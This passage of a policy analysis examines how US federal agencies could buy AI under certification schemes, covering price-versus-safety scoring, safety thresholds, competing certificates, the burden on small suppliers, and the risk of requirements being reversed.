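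Nominal prices would make this formula unworkable. If one developer offers its chatbot for $1 and a certified rival charges $20, the rival gets 1.5 points for price and remains 18.5 points behind even with its safety points. An agency could avoid this by comparing each price with a realistic cost estimate instead of the lowest bid.

A threshold is better for dangers that a lower price should never offset, but it gives suppliers no reward for exceeding it and may leave too few eligible suppliers. If the Pentagon, which has excluded Anthropic, set a 5% limit on cheating in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI would be the only listed developer it could buy from. That would conflict with the OMB's aim of avoiding dependence on a single vendor. An agency could set a modest threshold for the worst dangers and award points for measured results above it, so that a supplier gains from each improvement.

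### One certificate or several

If a government requires AI sellers to hold one particular certificate, the certificate's owner gets a captive market, but if it accepts several as equal, sellers may choose the easiest. FedRAMP is a compromise, with one public set of requirements and many accredited assessors. Sellers choose their own assessors under FedRAMP, and an AI version would need to improve on this. The government could assign assessors, or have a second assessor repeat a sample of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment.

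Federal officials were more hopeful about certificates in 2024, when NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* suggested that grading or certifying AI could help a market for trustworthy products grow, citing Energy Star and LEED. It also noted that gaining enough legitimacy and credibility would be difficult, and agreed with 23 state attorneys general that the evaluation process had to be transparent. A buyer applying that principle would accept a certificate only if its owner publishes the test methods and enough results to compare products, though the exact test questions could stay private.

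### Small suppliers

Many agencies buy AI from small firms that build on another company's model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its model provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had accepted that provider's non-negotiable click-through terms.

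The final clause is less severe. It requires contractors to use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, and its duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data. If there is a termination for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the affected order for shutting down the system. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked for the requirements to be phased in and warned that the compliance burden could fall unevenly.

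Certification would add a fixed cost that large firms can absorb more easily than small ones. A $50,000 audit is 0.5% of a $10 million contract but 25% of a $200,000 one. An agency could pay for small firms' audits, or let them bid uncertified and get certified only if they win. It could also accept the model developer's certificate for tests of the underlying model, so a small firm would pay only for tests of its finished product.

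### When the government changes its mind

Suppliers have little assurance that the current federal requirements will last. The OMB's neutrality memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. GSA issued its clause as a departure from its ordinary regulations. It can rescind that departure and has not yet begun formal rulemaking. The clause banned foreign AI in March 2026, but by October it only limited foreign control. Anthropic was excluded about eight months after receiving a new Pentagon contract.

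A statute would be harder to reverse, as Energy Star's survival in federal purchasing suggests. Without a statute, an agency could promise a year's notice before it stops accepting a certificate, or honour it until existing contracts end. If California, a few large cities and some foreign governments all accepted the same certificate, a developer could still have customers who valued it after a change of president.

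A certificate would also be safer from such disputes if it kept test results separate from limits on use. The Pentagon could then require a model that resists hijacking without agreeing to a developer's policy on weapons, and a city could require both the test results and the limits. If the two were combined, the Pentagon would have to reject the whole certificate, including the tests it wanted, to avoid the limits on use.
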